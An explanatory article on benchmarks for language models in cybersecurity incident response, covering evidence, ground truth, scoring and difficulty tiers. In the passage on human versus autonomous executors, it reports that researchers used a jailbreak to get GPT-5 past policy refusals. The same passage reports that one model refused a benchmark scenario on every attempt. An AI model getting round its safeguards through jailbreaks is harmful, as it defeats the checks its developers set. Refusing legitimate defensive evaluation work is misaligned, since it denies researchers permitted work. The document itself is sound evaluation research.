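# Evaluating language models on cybersecurity incident response: difficulty tiers, sub-task scores and comparisons between model versions

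## What incident response involves and what a benchmark can test

Incident response is the work of detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from a cyberattack. In many organisations it starts in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's systems and handles security alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes how SOCs struggle with the number and variety of these alerts, and how vendors have begun to explore using language models to help. Benchmarks measure how well the models do this work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so different models can take the same test. In incident response, the tasks usually consist of the traces of an attack, and the score depends on how much the model finds out about the attack and how good its proposed repairs are.

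### One small intrusion, from alert to recovery

Suppose a company runs a Linux server that its administrators log in to over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. An attacker's program guesses the weak password on one account, logs in and installs a miner, which uses the server's processor to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. The program also adds a line to cron, the Linux job scheduler, that restarts the miner within minutes if somebody stops it.

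Attacks like this are routine. The security company Kaspersky contained one in Brazil, where malware called Outlaw had entered a Linux machine over SSH. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases one of its ten test machines on nearly the same sequence: a guessed administrator password, a miner, and three mechanisms to keep it in place.

The SOC first sees an alert, an automatic warning from monitoring software. Here the trigger might be a process that has kept the processor at full load for an hour. The cause could be an attack or a badly written backup script, so an analyst opens the logs, which are dated records of logins, commands and connections. The login log contains several hundred failed attempts from one address and then a successful one.

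Next the analyst looks for forensic artefacts, the traces an attack leaves on the machine, such as files, altered settings and running processes. Kaspersky's investigators found a hidden directory, a modified copy of the miner XMRig named kswapd0 (also the name of a legitimate part of Linux), and an SSH key that the attackers had installed when they deleted the user's SSH settings. The key was the most serious find because it would let the attackers back in even after a change of password. Security analysts use the term persistence for a mechanism like this, which lets the attacker's access or software survive a reboot or a cleanup. The cron job is another example, and Elastic, a security company that analysed the same malware, also found persistence through cron.

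Containment means keeping the incident from growing. The team might cut the server off from the network, and should do so quickly here because, according to Elastic, Outlaw uses each infected machine to guess passwords on its neighbours. Remediation means removing what the attacker left and fixing the weakness that let the attacker in. The team stops the miner, deletes its files, removes the cron line and the attacker's key, changes the password and, preferably, turns off password logins. If the team only stops the miner, cron will restart it. Finally, the team returns the server to service, checks that it works normally, and monitors it for a while.

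### Detect, Respond and Recover

The usual reference for these stages is a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Special Publication 800-61. Its third revision, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, replaced a version from 2012. It sorts all of an organisation's security work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation. The response itself consists of the other three:

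- **Detect** covers monitoring and the analysis of anything suspicious, up to the point where somebody declares an incident. A single login attempt is only an "event". An incident actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or breaks a law or security policy.
- **Respond** covers what the team does about the declared incident: setting priorities, working out what happened and why, informing those who need to know, containing the attack and eradicating it.
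- **Recover** covers the return to normal operation, for instance from clean backups, with checks that the restored systems work and that no trace of the attacker came back with them.

Most of the investigation therefore falls under Respond, which can confuse readers of benchmark papers. The "detection" score reported by Wang and colleagues measures how well a model found and explained the problems on a machine already known to be compromised. NIST would class much of this as incident analysis, which is part of Respond.

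When the 2012 guide was written, by Nelson and colleagues' account, a team could usually finish with an incident in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new revision leaves out detailed instructions for each step because these change too often and vary too much between organisations. A benchmark builder can therefore use NIST's stages, but the guide doesn't provide correct answers to score against. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *IRCopilot*, had security experts break 12 practice machines into 130 sub-tasks (separately scored steps) and mapped each one to a step in the NIST guide. The sub-tasks fall into 27 types, including system log analysis, scheduled task analysis and the termination of malicious processes. The miner case would need all three.

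### A shared catalogue of attacks

NIST's guide supplies names for what defenders do. For what attackers do, most of the field uses ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that maintains it, describes as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques grounded in real-world observations. A tactic is a goal, such as persistence. A technique is a way of reaching it, and each technique has a number. The small intrusion above looks like this:

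| What the attacker did | ATT&CK technique | Where an investigator could find it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed the password | Brute Force, T1110 | Login log | Change the password, turn off password logins |
| Added a scheduled job | Cron, T1053.003 | Cron's configuration files | Remove the job |
| Added an SSH key | SSH Authorized Keys, T1098.004 | The user's SSH folder | Remove the key |
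| Mined cryptocurrency | Resource Hijacking, T1496 | Running processes, network connections | Stop the process, delete its files |

With shared technique numbers, analysts can see that two incidents overlap even when the file names and addresses differ. Kaspersky's list for the Brazilian case and Wang and colleagues' list for their test machine both contain T1110, T1053.003 and T1496. A benchmark builder can also check how much of the catalogue the tasks cover. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 (October 2026) has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems alone.

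ATT&CK's tactic labels can change between versions. In April 2026, MITRE split "Defense Evasion" into Stealth and Defense Impairment, and Kaspersky's table lists five techniques under the old name. Anyone who reports scores by tactic should record which version of ATT&CK they used.

### Language models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a neural network, trained on a very large body of text, that can interpret and produce ordinary language and code. By itself, it only takes in a prompt and returns a response, so it cannot open a log file.

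Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, describe an agent as a model working in a loop. It observes the current state, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, and reasons about the result before choosing again. On a hacked server, an agent might list the running processes, notice a cryptocurrency miner, check the cron jobs, and continue investigating until it writes its report. Their review of 100 papers on security agents found that researchers use the word "agent" both for one model with a few tools and for a team of models with separate planners, executors and critics.

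The harness is the software around the model that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and planning steps, so a score depends on both the model and the harness. Wang and colleagues ran 23 models in a single harness, OpenCode, with the same instructions and tools, so that differences between the scores would come from the models. They also tried adding a written routine based on how professional responders work, with no answers in it. With it, GPT-5.4's score for its repair plan on the miner machine went from 26% to 83%.

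A harness can include a person. Lin and colleagues had a human expert carry out the model's instructions without contributing any ideas. This setup tests how well the model decides what to do next, but not how well it would work alone at a command line.

### Four things a test can ask for

Benchmarks that all claim to measure "cybersecurity" ability ask for very different things.

**Recalled knowledge.** *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) includes 2,036 multiple-choice questions about the security of industrial control systems, to be answered from memory. One is about what an attacker gains by setting up a "rogue master" in such a system (the answer is the ability to send control messages to its devices). For the miner, an equivalent question would be which ATT&CK technique covers cron jobs. Such questions are easy to write and mark, but a model may know what cron is and still fail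 to check it during an incident.

**Answers about supplied material.** The model gets a document and has to read it correctly. Bhusal and colleagues gave models descriptions of software vulnerabilities published in 2024, after the models' training data ended, and asked whether statements about them were true or false. They also asked similar questions without the descriptions, where the correct answer is that there is not enough information. In the miner case, the tester would paste in the login log and ask which address got in. Analysts use this skill all day, but it is the easier half of the job because the tester has already picked out the right log.

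In **an investigation with tools**, the model gets the evidence in bulk and must decide where to look. The benchmark by Jajodia and colleagues has 229 questions about 25 such incidents, and the agent uses command-line tools to examine material such as recorded network traffic and copies of a computer's memory. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) gives separate credit for novel findings, which are facts that were not in the alert and that an agent could only get by querying a tool. It calls repeating the alert's contents "alert parroting". For example, if the alert reports a suspicious process called kswapd0, a report that explains at length that kswapd0 is suspicious gets no credit for a novel finding, but one that mentions a foreign SSH key missing from the alert does.

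**A remediation plan or action.** Wang and colleagues graded each model's written repair plan separately from its findings, and all 23 models scored lower on the plan. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning. The models often got the first steps right (kill the process, delete the file) but tended to leave out later ones, such as replacing leaked passwords or checking that the business's own service still ran.

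Proposing a repair is still weaker evidence of ability than carrying it out. The agents in that study worked on a read-only copy of the disk, so none of their proposed repairs could fail or take down a working service. A test on a live practice machine can reveal failed repairs and outages if someone checks the machine afterwards.

Investigation and remediation matter most to a SOC that wants a model to handle incidents. A model probably needs to score well on recall and reading to do either, but high scores on those are weak evidence that it can.

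### Why no single string can settle the score

Many security benchmarks use the format of a capture-the-flag contest. The organisers hide a short string, the flag, in a system, and the player has to break in and copy it. Such a contest has one goal and one correct answer, so a program can mark it instantly. The flag is also fairly good evidence that the player solved the problem, because it is hard to get any other way.

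Jajodia and colleagues point out that an analyst responding to an incident has several objectives at once: finding out who was involved, where it happened and how it unfolded. An agent might identify the miner and the attacker's address but miss the SSH key, and someone has to decide how much credit that earns. The answers are also written in prose, so the same finding can be worded in different ways. "Root's crontab relaunches the miner" and "a scheduled task restarts kswapd0" mean the same thing but share almost no words. Wang and colleagues therefore abandoned exact matching and had other language models grade the reports against a list of specific checkpoints.

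It is also hard for an investigator to know when to stop. A capture-the-flag player is finished on finding the flag, but an investigator who has found two persistence mechanisms gets no signal that there is a third. Wang and colleagues reproduced this problem in their test machines, where only 30–40% of the attacker's actions set off alerts and the rest left silent changes on the disk. The 23 models averaged 58.8% on detecting persistence, well below the 75.4% they averaged on things like malicious files and processes. A conventional scanner, which compares the disk with known patterns, scored 2.1% on persistence. To score completeness, a benchmark's builder needs a full list of what the attacker did, and such a list may not exist for a real incident.

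An agent can also reach a correct verdict by luck. Of the 794 cases in Begimher and colleagues' benchmark, 475 are real attacks and 319 are harmless activity that looks suspicious. An agent that called every case an attack would be right 60% of the time without opening a log, but it would be useless to a SOC, which needs false alarms dismissed. In the 319 harmless cases, the agent has to find evidence that the activity was innocent.

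Finally, competent people can disagree about the right response. Nelson and colleagues note that a team may want to restore service quickly or leave the attacker in place for a while to learn more, and that each choice has drawbacks. The company with the miner could clean its server or wipe it and rebuild from a backup. Which is better depends on what the server does, how good the backup is, and how sure the team is that it has found everything. A scoring rule that gives credit for only one of these responses will mark down sensible answers.

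Some practice platforms fit incidents into the contest format by asking only questions with short fixed answers or by planting flags among the evidence. This makes marking easy again, but it can change what the model tries to do. In one failure that Lin and colleagues reproduce, the model responded to a hacked Linux machine by proposing to search the disk, memory and network traffic for the word "flag", although a real attacker would not have left a flag.

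## Making the incident tasks and fixing the correct answers

A benchmark can give credit for partial progress only if its tasks have steps that somebody can check one by one. Lin and colleagues published such a benchmark together with a harness called IRCopilot. It has only 12 machines, so it is small enough to examine in detail, and building it required the choices every benchmark builder faces: where to get the incidents, what evidence to hand over, who runs the commands, how to word the questions, and how to establish the correct answers. Later benchmarks differ from it on most of these choices.

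### Where the incidents come from

Real incidents would make the most realistic tasks, but companies seldom release the evidence, and simulating an incident convincingly takes expertise and infrastructure. Task designers have found several ways to work around these problems.

The cheapest way to make incident tasks is to borrow practice machines, which are computers that a training platform has set up with traces of an attack for students to investigate. Lin and colleagues reviewed the incident-response exercises on three platforms. TryHackMe sells subscriptions, and XuanJi charges by time. ZGSF, a security laboratory's free channel, adapts its machines from real attacks after removing private information. They chose 12 machines running Windows or Linux, with incidents that include ransomware, a tampered website and a cryptocurrency miner on a Windows machine.

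Three security experts helped design the benchmark. Each had more than five years of experience, the CISSP professional certificate and several published vulnerability discoveries. The 130 sub-tasks average about 11 per machine. Seven of the 27 sub-task types belong to detection (finding open network ports, for example), 15 to response and five to recovery.

Practice machines save money because somebody else has already built them. They probably contain fewer dead ends than a real server, since students have to be able to solve them. Students also publish write-ups (step-by-step solutions), which may end up in a model's training data, so Lin and colleagues favoured recent, less widely copied exercises. Their test is also hard to repeat, because two of the platforms charge for access and the machines may have changed.

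SIABench, the benchmark by Jajodia and colleagues, also uses training exercises, from TryHackMe, CyberDefenders and Blue Team Labs Online, but its incidents come as files, so a tester who keeps them can run the same incident years later. The team chose free exercises with public write-ups, which keeps the dataset open but makes it more likely that a model has seen the solutions. Of the 25 incidents, eight are based on recorded network traffic (87 questions), seven on copies of memory or disks (60), six on malware (46) and four on other material, such as phishing emails (36).

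SIABench has a second part for alert triage, the job of deciding whether an alert is real. Jajodia and colleagues took two research datasets of network traffic with the harmful connections already labeled, and ran two free intrusion detection programs, Snort and Suricata, on them. They turned the resulting alerts into 135 cases, 55 real attacks and 80 false alarms. This method produces many cases with little effort, although each case has only one question.

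Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, attacked their own servers. They first analysed alerts and weaknesses from 372 cloud servers that real attackers had broken into, and chose their ten scenarios to resemble that mix. Building a scenario took 12 stages:

1. Design a blueprint of the attack.
2. Write the attack scripts.
3. Choose the victim server.
4. Install its software.
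5. Check that it is ready.
6. Take a clean copy of its disk.
7. Set up the attacking machine.
8. Carry out the attack.
9. Verify that the attack worked.
10. Collect the alerts and scan results.
11. Validate the remediation.
12. Copy the disk again.

The team allowed only real weaknesses, and the attack had to arrive over the network, so nobody could plant a malicious file on the disk. This gives more realistic traces, because a real attack produces side effects that a person planting evidence would forget. Each incident takes a lot of work, though, because experts have to audit the blueprint, review the scripts and check the finished product. Once the disk copy exists, every model gets the same evidence. The scenarios were new to the models when the team made them, but they are now public, so that advantage will fade.

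Companies that handle incidents for customers can also build tasks from their own records. Begimher and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), took 129 incident patterns from the company's internal response records and removed everything that could identify a customer. For each pattern, a program called Once Upon A Threat sets up a similar cloud environment, with servers, storage and user permissions. It then replays the steps of the attack in their original order, but faster, from a computer in a separate AWS account. In a case of leaked credentials, it might use the stolen keys to take on roles in other accounts, list the stored files and copy them out. AWS records these actions in its ordinary logs.

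That produced 129 starting cases. To get to 794, the team had a language model write variations with different resource names, regions, times and sometimes techniques. Security engineers reviewed every variation and rejected about 15% as unrealistic or too thin on evidence. This takes much less work than designing 794 attacks, but the benchmark contains less independent information than its size suggests, because there are about six cases per pattern and a model that misunderstands one pattern may well fail all six. Some cases also come only partly from the original records, because the team added a real attack to the same environment when a record turned out to be a false alarm.

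SIR-Bench is the most secret benchmark in the group because Begimher and colleagues had planned a public release but not yet made one when they described it in April 2026. As a result, outsiders can't inspect the cases or repeat the test.

A builder can also simulate the data of a whole SOC. *Closing the Gap in Cyber Resilience*, a consultancy's article, describes how ExCyTIn-Bench puts agents in simulated SOCs with data from Microsoft Sentinel, which collects and searches security logs, and from related Microsoft cloud services. The attack's traces are spread across many kinds of records, as they would be in a company. The attacks are still simulations, and an agent trained on one vendor's logs may do worse on another's.

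The newest incident tasks are the defensive part of Sec-ACE, a benchmark that Yang and Karbasi (2026) announced for Cisco on 2 December 2026 in *Sec-ACE*. Most of the benchmark's 1,294 tasks involve attacking systems. According to Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, 37 scenarios with 325 questions cover incident investigation. Agents study Windows activity records, reconstruct what attackers did and analyse phishing campaigns. Some of the records come from Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions in many company networks. Cisco has released the code, so other teams can repeat the test, but developers can also train future models on it.

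| Benchmark | Incidents | Evidence | Scored items | Who runs commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRCopilot, Lin and colleagues | 12 practice machines | The machine itself | 130 sub-tasks | A person, on the model's instructions |
| SIABench, Jajodia and colleagues | 25 training exercises; 135 alerts | Files, such as network recordings | 229 questions; 135 verdicts | An agent |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Simulated attacks | Microsoft security logs | Questions generated from incident graphs | An agent |
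| SIR-Bench, Begimher and colleagues | 794 cases from 129 real patterns | AWS logs and cloud resources | 794 verdicts, plus findings | An agent |
| SecRespond, Wang and colleagues | 10 servers attacked for the purpose | Disk copy, alerts, scan results | 280 checkpoints | An agent |
| Sec-ACE (defence), Yang and Karbasi | 37 scenarios | Windows and phishing data | 325 questions | An agent |

Lin and colleagues also tried real incidents, outside their main benchmark. XuanJi had anonymised and published five personal computers and servers that real attackers had compromised. One case is called kswapd0, the same name as the disguised miner in the Outlaw attack. Each of these machines has three to six tasks, far fewer than the practice machines, probably because nobody had the attacker's script to write questions from.

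### What evidence the model gets

An investigator can do the most on a live machine, including listing running processes, watching network connections, and stopping the miner to see whether it comes back. None of this is possible on a copy of a disk. In SecRespond's version of the miner case, the agent can find the mining program's file, its log and the cron line that starts it, but it can tell that the miner was running only from an alert.

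The choice of alerts also determines how much the agent has to discover alone. Wang and colleagues set the share of silent actions (60–70%) in advance, and experts checked the alert coverage while the team collected the data. Because the figure is a design choice, a SOC can't use it to estimate how much its own monitoring misses.

The proportion also varies between scenarios. On the miner machine, the agent gets five alerts, including one about the suspicious cron job. On another server, where the attacker got in through a Redis database with no password, there are two alerts. Both concern a reverse shell, a connection that the victim's machine opens to the attacker's computer and that lets the attacker type commands. There are none for the attacker's SSH key, a cron job, a script that runs at each login or another that runs at startup. The attacker also forged the date on the miner's file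 to mislead anyone reconstructing the timeline. An agent that investigates only the alerts would miss most of this.

SIR-Bench relies on CloudTrail, the AWS log of requests to its cloud services. CloudTrail records when somebody creates a user, changes a permission or opens a storage folder, but nothing about the programs or files inside a server. It therefore works well for cases of stolen cloud credentials but badly for the 127 cases in which someone ran, or appeared to run, a malicious file. For example, a miner that cron restarts every few minutes would not appear in the log. Begimher and colleagues want to add records from inside the servers later.

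Builders may also shrink the evidence so that models can process it. Jajodia and colleagues cut their traffic recordings for the triage cases into pieces of about 10,000 packets. The originals often had more than 100,000 packets and took up several gigabytes. Cutting them makes the test practical to run, but it removes part of the job, since an analyst with the full recording has to find the relevant stretch first.

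### A human executor or an autonomous agent

In Lin and colleagues' evaluation, a human expert carries out the model's instructions and must follow even poor ones. One task was to find hidden accounts the attacker had created on a Windows machine. The models suggested the command `net user`, which doesn't list all such accounts. An expert might have known to look in the registry, the Windows settings database, but suggesting this would have tested the expert instead of the model.

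This arrangement works with any model that can write text, and a person can operate graphical programs that an agent limited to a command line can't. When a model fails, the cause is more likely to be a bad plan or a wrong command than a badly formatted request to the harness.

But the human executor is hard to standardise. Given an instruction like "check the log for anything unusual", the executor must decide which log to check and how much of it to copy back, and an experienced responder may select the useful lines without meaning to. Lin and colleagues kept the prompts and environments identical across models, but that doesn't fully solve the problem. A stricter protocol would require the executor to refuse vague instructions and return the complete output of each command.

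Labour is the other constraint. Testing five models once on each of 12 machines takes 60 investigations, which a small team can run by hand. Begimher and colleagues ran their agent ten times on all 794 cases, and those 7,940 investigations are too many to enter by hand.

The other benchmarks in the table let an agent work alone. SIABench's agent can open or close a command line, run a tool, or move on when it has an answer or gives up. To answer a question about port scanning (probing a machine for open entry points), it might open a command line, run the traffic analyser tshark on the recording, and see that one address has tried to connect to many ports on another. After each step, the model summarises the output in a separate call, because security tools can print far more text than a model can usefully read. If the output is very long, the harness cuts it into segments, and the model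 updates its summary as it reads each one.

Automation also causes problems. OpenAI's o3-mini at first failed to call the tools properly, so Jajodia and colleagues added a sentence to its prompt telling it always to do so before responding. GPT-5 triggered policy-violation errors on some tasks, so the team used a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model disregard its restrictions, to get it through all the scenarios. This let them measure what GPT-5 can do, but a SOC using the model normally might get a refusal. In SecRespond, Claude Opus 4.7 refused the scenario about a self-spreading software package on every attempt, so Wang and colleagues averaged its score over the other nine.

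The Sec-ACE harness gives each task an isolated workspace and a resource limit, and it records every tool call the agent makes, along with the time, text volume and cost. A builder can use this record to check whether the model misread a log or reached the resource limit, and can rerun the task under a different limit.

Whether a human or the model runs the commands in a test should depend on the intended use. If analysts will ask the model for advice and type the commands themselves, a human executor is a reasonable stand-in for them. If the model will investigate alerts on its own overnight, the test has to include its mistakes with tools, and a score from a human-run test would probably overstate its ability.

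### Questions that give the attack away

Training platforms write their questions to lead students through an attack, so the wording can reveal much of what happened. One sub-task in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues asks for "the moment the hacker reads the stored key from the file". From this question, a model can learn that the attacker read a key stored in a file. It still has to find the right record, and the models failed because they suggested general file-access events, while Windows logs operations on cryptographic keys under a separate event number, 5058. The question therefore tests knowledge of Windows logging well, but it can't show whether the model would have thought to look for a stolen key.

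A senior SOC expert who worked on SIABench objected to questions that assume what the model should find out, and Jajodia and colleagues rewrote theirs. One original question was "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" The new version makes the model establish whether a scan took place by first asking "Is there any evidence of port scanning in the network traffic?" and requesting the address only if there is.

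They also took out details that pointed to a particular technology, such as the mention of a PowerShell script in a question about stolen passwords. They removed numbers, so a question about the attacker's "two IP addresses" became one about whether any suspicious addresses had been in contact with the server. They dropped questions that a model could answer only from outside knowledge, such as the name of a ransomware family. Dropping these questions makes the test a purer measure of reasoning from evidence, but slightly less like real work, where analysts look such things up all the time.

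The rewrites remove only part of the hint. "Is there any evidence of port scanning?" no longer presupposes a scan, but it still names the technique to look for. All 25 incidents are real attacks, so a model could also learn to assume that the answer is yes. The version about suspicious addresses is better because it names no technique. A builder would need to mix in questions about things that never happened, so that "no" is sometimes correct, to remove the hint altogether.

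Jajodia and colleagues asked 14 security professionals and researchers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether the new wording was closer to real investigations. Those with less than a year in a SOC gave an average rating of 3.35, and the more experienced ones gave 3.22. These ratings are mild support because participants saw each original question next to a description of its bias and the method used to fix it, which would encourage most people to agree. The survey also couldn't show whether the new questions are harder for a model.

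Even neutral questions reveal some of the investigation's path when the model sees them all together. SIABench's agent gets them one at a time, partly because a model might otherwise focus on one and neglect the rest, and partly because an analyst's next question often depends on the last answer.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by asking no specific questions. Their agent receives the evidence and has to write four documents, deciding what belongs in each: a report on the intrusion, one on software vulnerabilities, one on unsafe settings, and a remediation plan. In the miner case, the agent should write in the vulnerability report that the attacker used no known software flaw, since a weak password was enough. A model that always reports a flaw would get this wrong. The open format makes marking much harder.

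### Establishing what actually happened

Every scored item needs a correct answer, which researchers call the ground truth. For their borrowed exercises, Jajodia and colleagues worked out the answers from official and public write-ups, then checked each one against the files. They also confirmed that every task could be solved with command-line tools, since some of the original exercises relied on graphical programs. Without that check, an agent might fail a question because it lacked the tools to answer it.

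A write-up may be incomplete, however, because its author was answering the platform's questions and had little reason to document anything else. If the attacker also left a second SSH key that no question mentions, a model that finds it gets no credit. This matters little for a test made of fixed questions but would be a serious flaw in one presented as a measure of complete investigations.

For staged attacks, the builder has the attack script and knows every action. But some actions leave no usable evidence, and some conclusions need several pieces of evidence together, so the script can't serve directly as the answer key. Begimher and colleagues first used a program to match each action to the log entries it produced. Engineers then added findings that require inference. For example, if the log shows a new user account and, shortly afterwards, a new access key for it, an investigator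 should conclude that the attacker has secured a way back in. The engineers also removed findings that nobody could reasonably get from the available logs.

Removing the findings that CloudTrail couldn't support is important because an agent would otherwise lose marks for missing things it had no evidence of. The engineers may not have removed them all. Begimher and colleagues attribute their agent's poor results on malicious files to gaps in CloudTrail. But if every unsupported finding had been removed, those gaps would have shortened the list of expected findings without making the agent miss more of them. Either some impossible findings stayed in, or the remaining ones were unusually hard to spot.

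False alarms need as much care. Those in SIR-Bench include routine administration that resembles an attack and storage folders that a company had made public on purpose. For SIABench's triage cases, the correct answers come from traffic labels. Jajodia and colleagues matched each alert to labelled connections by time, addresses and ports, and counted it as real if it matched only malicious ones. The method is quick and anyone can repeat it, but any mistake in the original labels carries over into the benchmark.

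ExCyTIn-Bench generates its questions and answers together from incident graphs. These graphs link, for example, an alert to the account involved, and the account to the computer where somebody used it. A builder can give the model one point in the graph as background and ask for another a few links away. New questions take very little work to make because the graph already contains the answer and the route to it. A longer route should mean a harder question. However, anything missing from the graph can't become an answer, so the attacker's best-hidden actions are the most likely to be left out.

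It is harder to settle on a correct answer for remediation because several repairs may be acceptable. In another part of Sec-ACE, about fixing vulnerable software, a language model judges each fix, but Yang and Karbasi also report whether a known exploit still works against the repaired program and whether the program passes its hidden tests. An incident benchmark could similarly restore the infected server, apply the model's plan, restart the machine, and check whether the miner returns and the company's website still loads.

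### How experts check the answers

After drafting their sub-tasks, Lin and colleagues had the experts work through the machines independently and write down their steps. Where the experts took different routes, the team adjusted the sub-tasks to allow for more than one. Comparing routes is a good way to test whether a sub-task is necessary. If one expert reaches the end without checking the open ports, a model shouldn't lose marks for skipping that step. But Lin and colleagues don't report how often the experts' routes differed, so it is hard to judge how reliable the final list is.

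SIABench took six months of work and four rounds of review with the senior SOC expert, who had more than 25 years of experience, and two other practitioners. For SecRespond, experts wrote the checkpoints by hand, from 20 for one of the Windows servers to 45 for the server with the most backdoors and weaknesses. More checkpoints help show what a model missed, but each one adds a judgement that could be wrong.

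Begimher and colleagues provide the most useful check because they measured how often their labellers disagreed. Five engineers with three to eight years of experience did the work, with one labelling each case and a second reviewing it. The two agreed on whether the alert was real in 94.2% of cases. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the team also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their kappa was 0.87, which is high.

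The engineers agreed less on what a good investigation should find. For the novel findings, the average overlap between two engineers' lists was 81.3%, calculated as the number of findings on both lists divided by the number of different findings across the two. Two engineers who each listed ten findings and had nine in common would have an overlap of about 82%. That is good agreement for work of this kind, but a model may still lose marks for leaving out something that a competent engineer would also have left out.

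## Assigning difficulty tiers and checking that they hold

Benchmark builders usually sort tasks into difficulty tiers, most often easy, medium and hard. Scores for each tier show whether a model fails everywhere or only on the most complicated incidents, which a single average can't show. A security operations centre (SOC) needs to know this before it hands routine cases to a model. The tiers only help if the "hard" tasks are harder for models. Builders assign tiers based on expert judgement, the training platform's own label, how long people take, how often models succeed, or the structure of the attack, and each method has weaknesses.

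### Expert judgement and platform labels

The three experts who worked with Lin and colleagues used manual testing, discussion and "task completion rates" to sort the 12 practice machines into three easy, six medium and three hard. An advantage of expert labels is that they can be assigned before any model is tested. But Lin and colleagues don't state whose completion rates the experts used. If the rates came from students on the platforms, the tiers partly measure difficulty for students. If they came from language models, the tiers partly repeat the results they should help to explain. The labels also depend on the expert, since someone who reads the Windows registry every day will find a hidden account there faster than a Linux specialist.

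People are also poor at guessing what agents find easy. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, compares how hard people expected tasks to be with how hard agents found them. Of the tasks people expected to be hard, 76.3% were hard for agents. Of those people expected to be easy, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard, because the agents struggled to read the screen and operate its controls. In incident response, a graphical forensic program might cause the same trouble. People could also overestimate difficulty, since a long log that exhausts a person may be routine for a model.

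Jajodia and colleagues took the tier of each SIABench incident from the training platform that published it, and had a security professional check that the labels were consistent. This takes little effort, and the labels don't depend on the models under test. However, the three platforms may define "hard" differently. The labels also describe the original exercises, but Jajodia and colleagues reworded the questions and dropped those that needed outside knowledge. Either change could make an incident easier or harder than its label suggests.

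Contest organisers similarly give each challenge a points value before anyone has tried it. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) criticise two earlier benchmarks for relying on these points. They compare a challenge rated hardest in one of those benchmarks to one that a human team solved in 45 minutes. The hardest challenges in their own collection took teams several hours, so a challenge rated "hard" in one benchmark can be "medium" by the standards of another.

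### How long people take

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four professional contests. Zhang and colleagues graded their difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest team took to solve a challenge during the contest. It ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First solve time predicted success well for the models of 2024. Without hints, at least one agent solved 73% of the challenges with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, and none solved any challenge with a longer time.

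Other researchers have adopted the scale. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed security experts five Cybench challenges, with first solve times from 7 to 330 minutes, and asked how much a model that could solve each one would help a criminal write malware. They also report a later British government test with a different harness, in which five models each solved, on every attempt, at least 11 of the 14 challenges with first solve times up to 32 minutes. Both limits are now out of date, but the rise from 11 to 32 minutes shows that such a limit depends on the harness as well as the model.

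First solve times are also less objective than they look, as Zhang and colleagues' notes on the data show. One contest, HackTheBox, published no first solve times, so they used the fastest time among the eight teams that had solved every challenge. This excluded any team that solved one challenge faster but failed another. In another contest, the organisers announced the first solves of a challenge called MOTP after 4 hours and 52 minutes. They had released a second batch of challenges at the four-hour mark without listing what was in it. The organisers had labelled MOTP "easy", the kind of subjective label that first solve times were supposed to replace, and Zhang and colleagues relied on that label to assume that MOTP belonged to the second batch. They therefore recorded 52 minutes. If MOTP had been available from the start, the figure would be 292 minutes.

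The size of the contest also matters, because the fastest team will tend to be quicker when more teams compete. HackTheBox had 4,493 teams and another of the contests had 831. A team may also leave a challenge untouched for hours while it works on others.

Incident-response exercises aren't competitions with solve times to record, but a builder can time the experts who test the machines. Lin and colleagues' experts already worked through their assigned machines, so timing them would have taken little extra effort. The builder should stop timing when the expert completes the last sub-task, because an investigator can't know when there is nothing left to find. Even then, human time may be a better predictor of how much work a task takes than of whether an agent succeeds. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents needed no more than 150 steps on 20.8% of the tasks that people rated easy and on none of those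 rated hard, but they still failed many of the easy tasks.

### How often models succeed

A builder can also grade tasks by models' results instead of human data. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) did this for multiple-choice questions from professional certificates. It ranked the questions by the share of tested models that answered each one correctly, then split the list into equal thirds.

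This method is circular because it defines hard questions as those the models scored badly on, so the same models' average score has to fall from easy to hard. It would fall even if every question were equally difficult and the models guessed at random, since some questions would get fewer correct answers by chance and end up in the hard tier. The tiers can only be tested with models whose scores were not used to set them.

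Keppler and colleagues' harder "PRO" edition shows how large the effect could be. They removed every question that at least two of three small models had answered correctly. The score of one of the three, Ministral 3B, fell from 62% to 18%. Qwen2.5 7B, which they had not used as a filter, fell by 25 points. Ministral 3B is smaller and probably would have lost more anyway, but some of its 44-point drop must come from its use as a filter.

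Cutting the list into thirds also creates a hard tier even when few questions are hard. On two older sets of general security questions, even small models scored close to 100% on both the easy and medium tiers. Keppler and colleagues then had GPT-5 describe what distinguished the tiers and use the descriptions to sort unseen questions. The best descriptions averaged 39.0% on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) predicted difficulty somewhat better before any model had attempted the tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.40 (1 would mean a perfect ordering). Neither method is accurate enough to replace running a model on the tasks.

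Which tasks are hard also varies between models. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, the task scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlate at only 0.42. On 14 tasks their scores differ by 40 points or more, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six, so a tier based on the average score could be wrong for both models.

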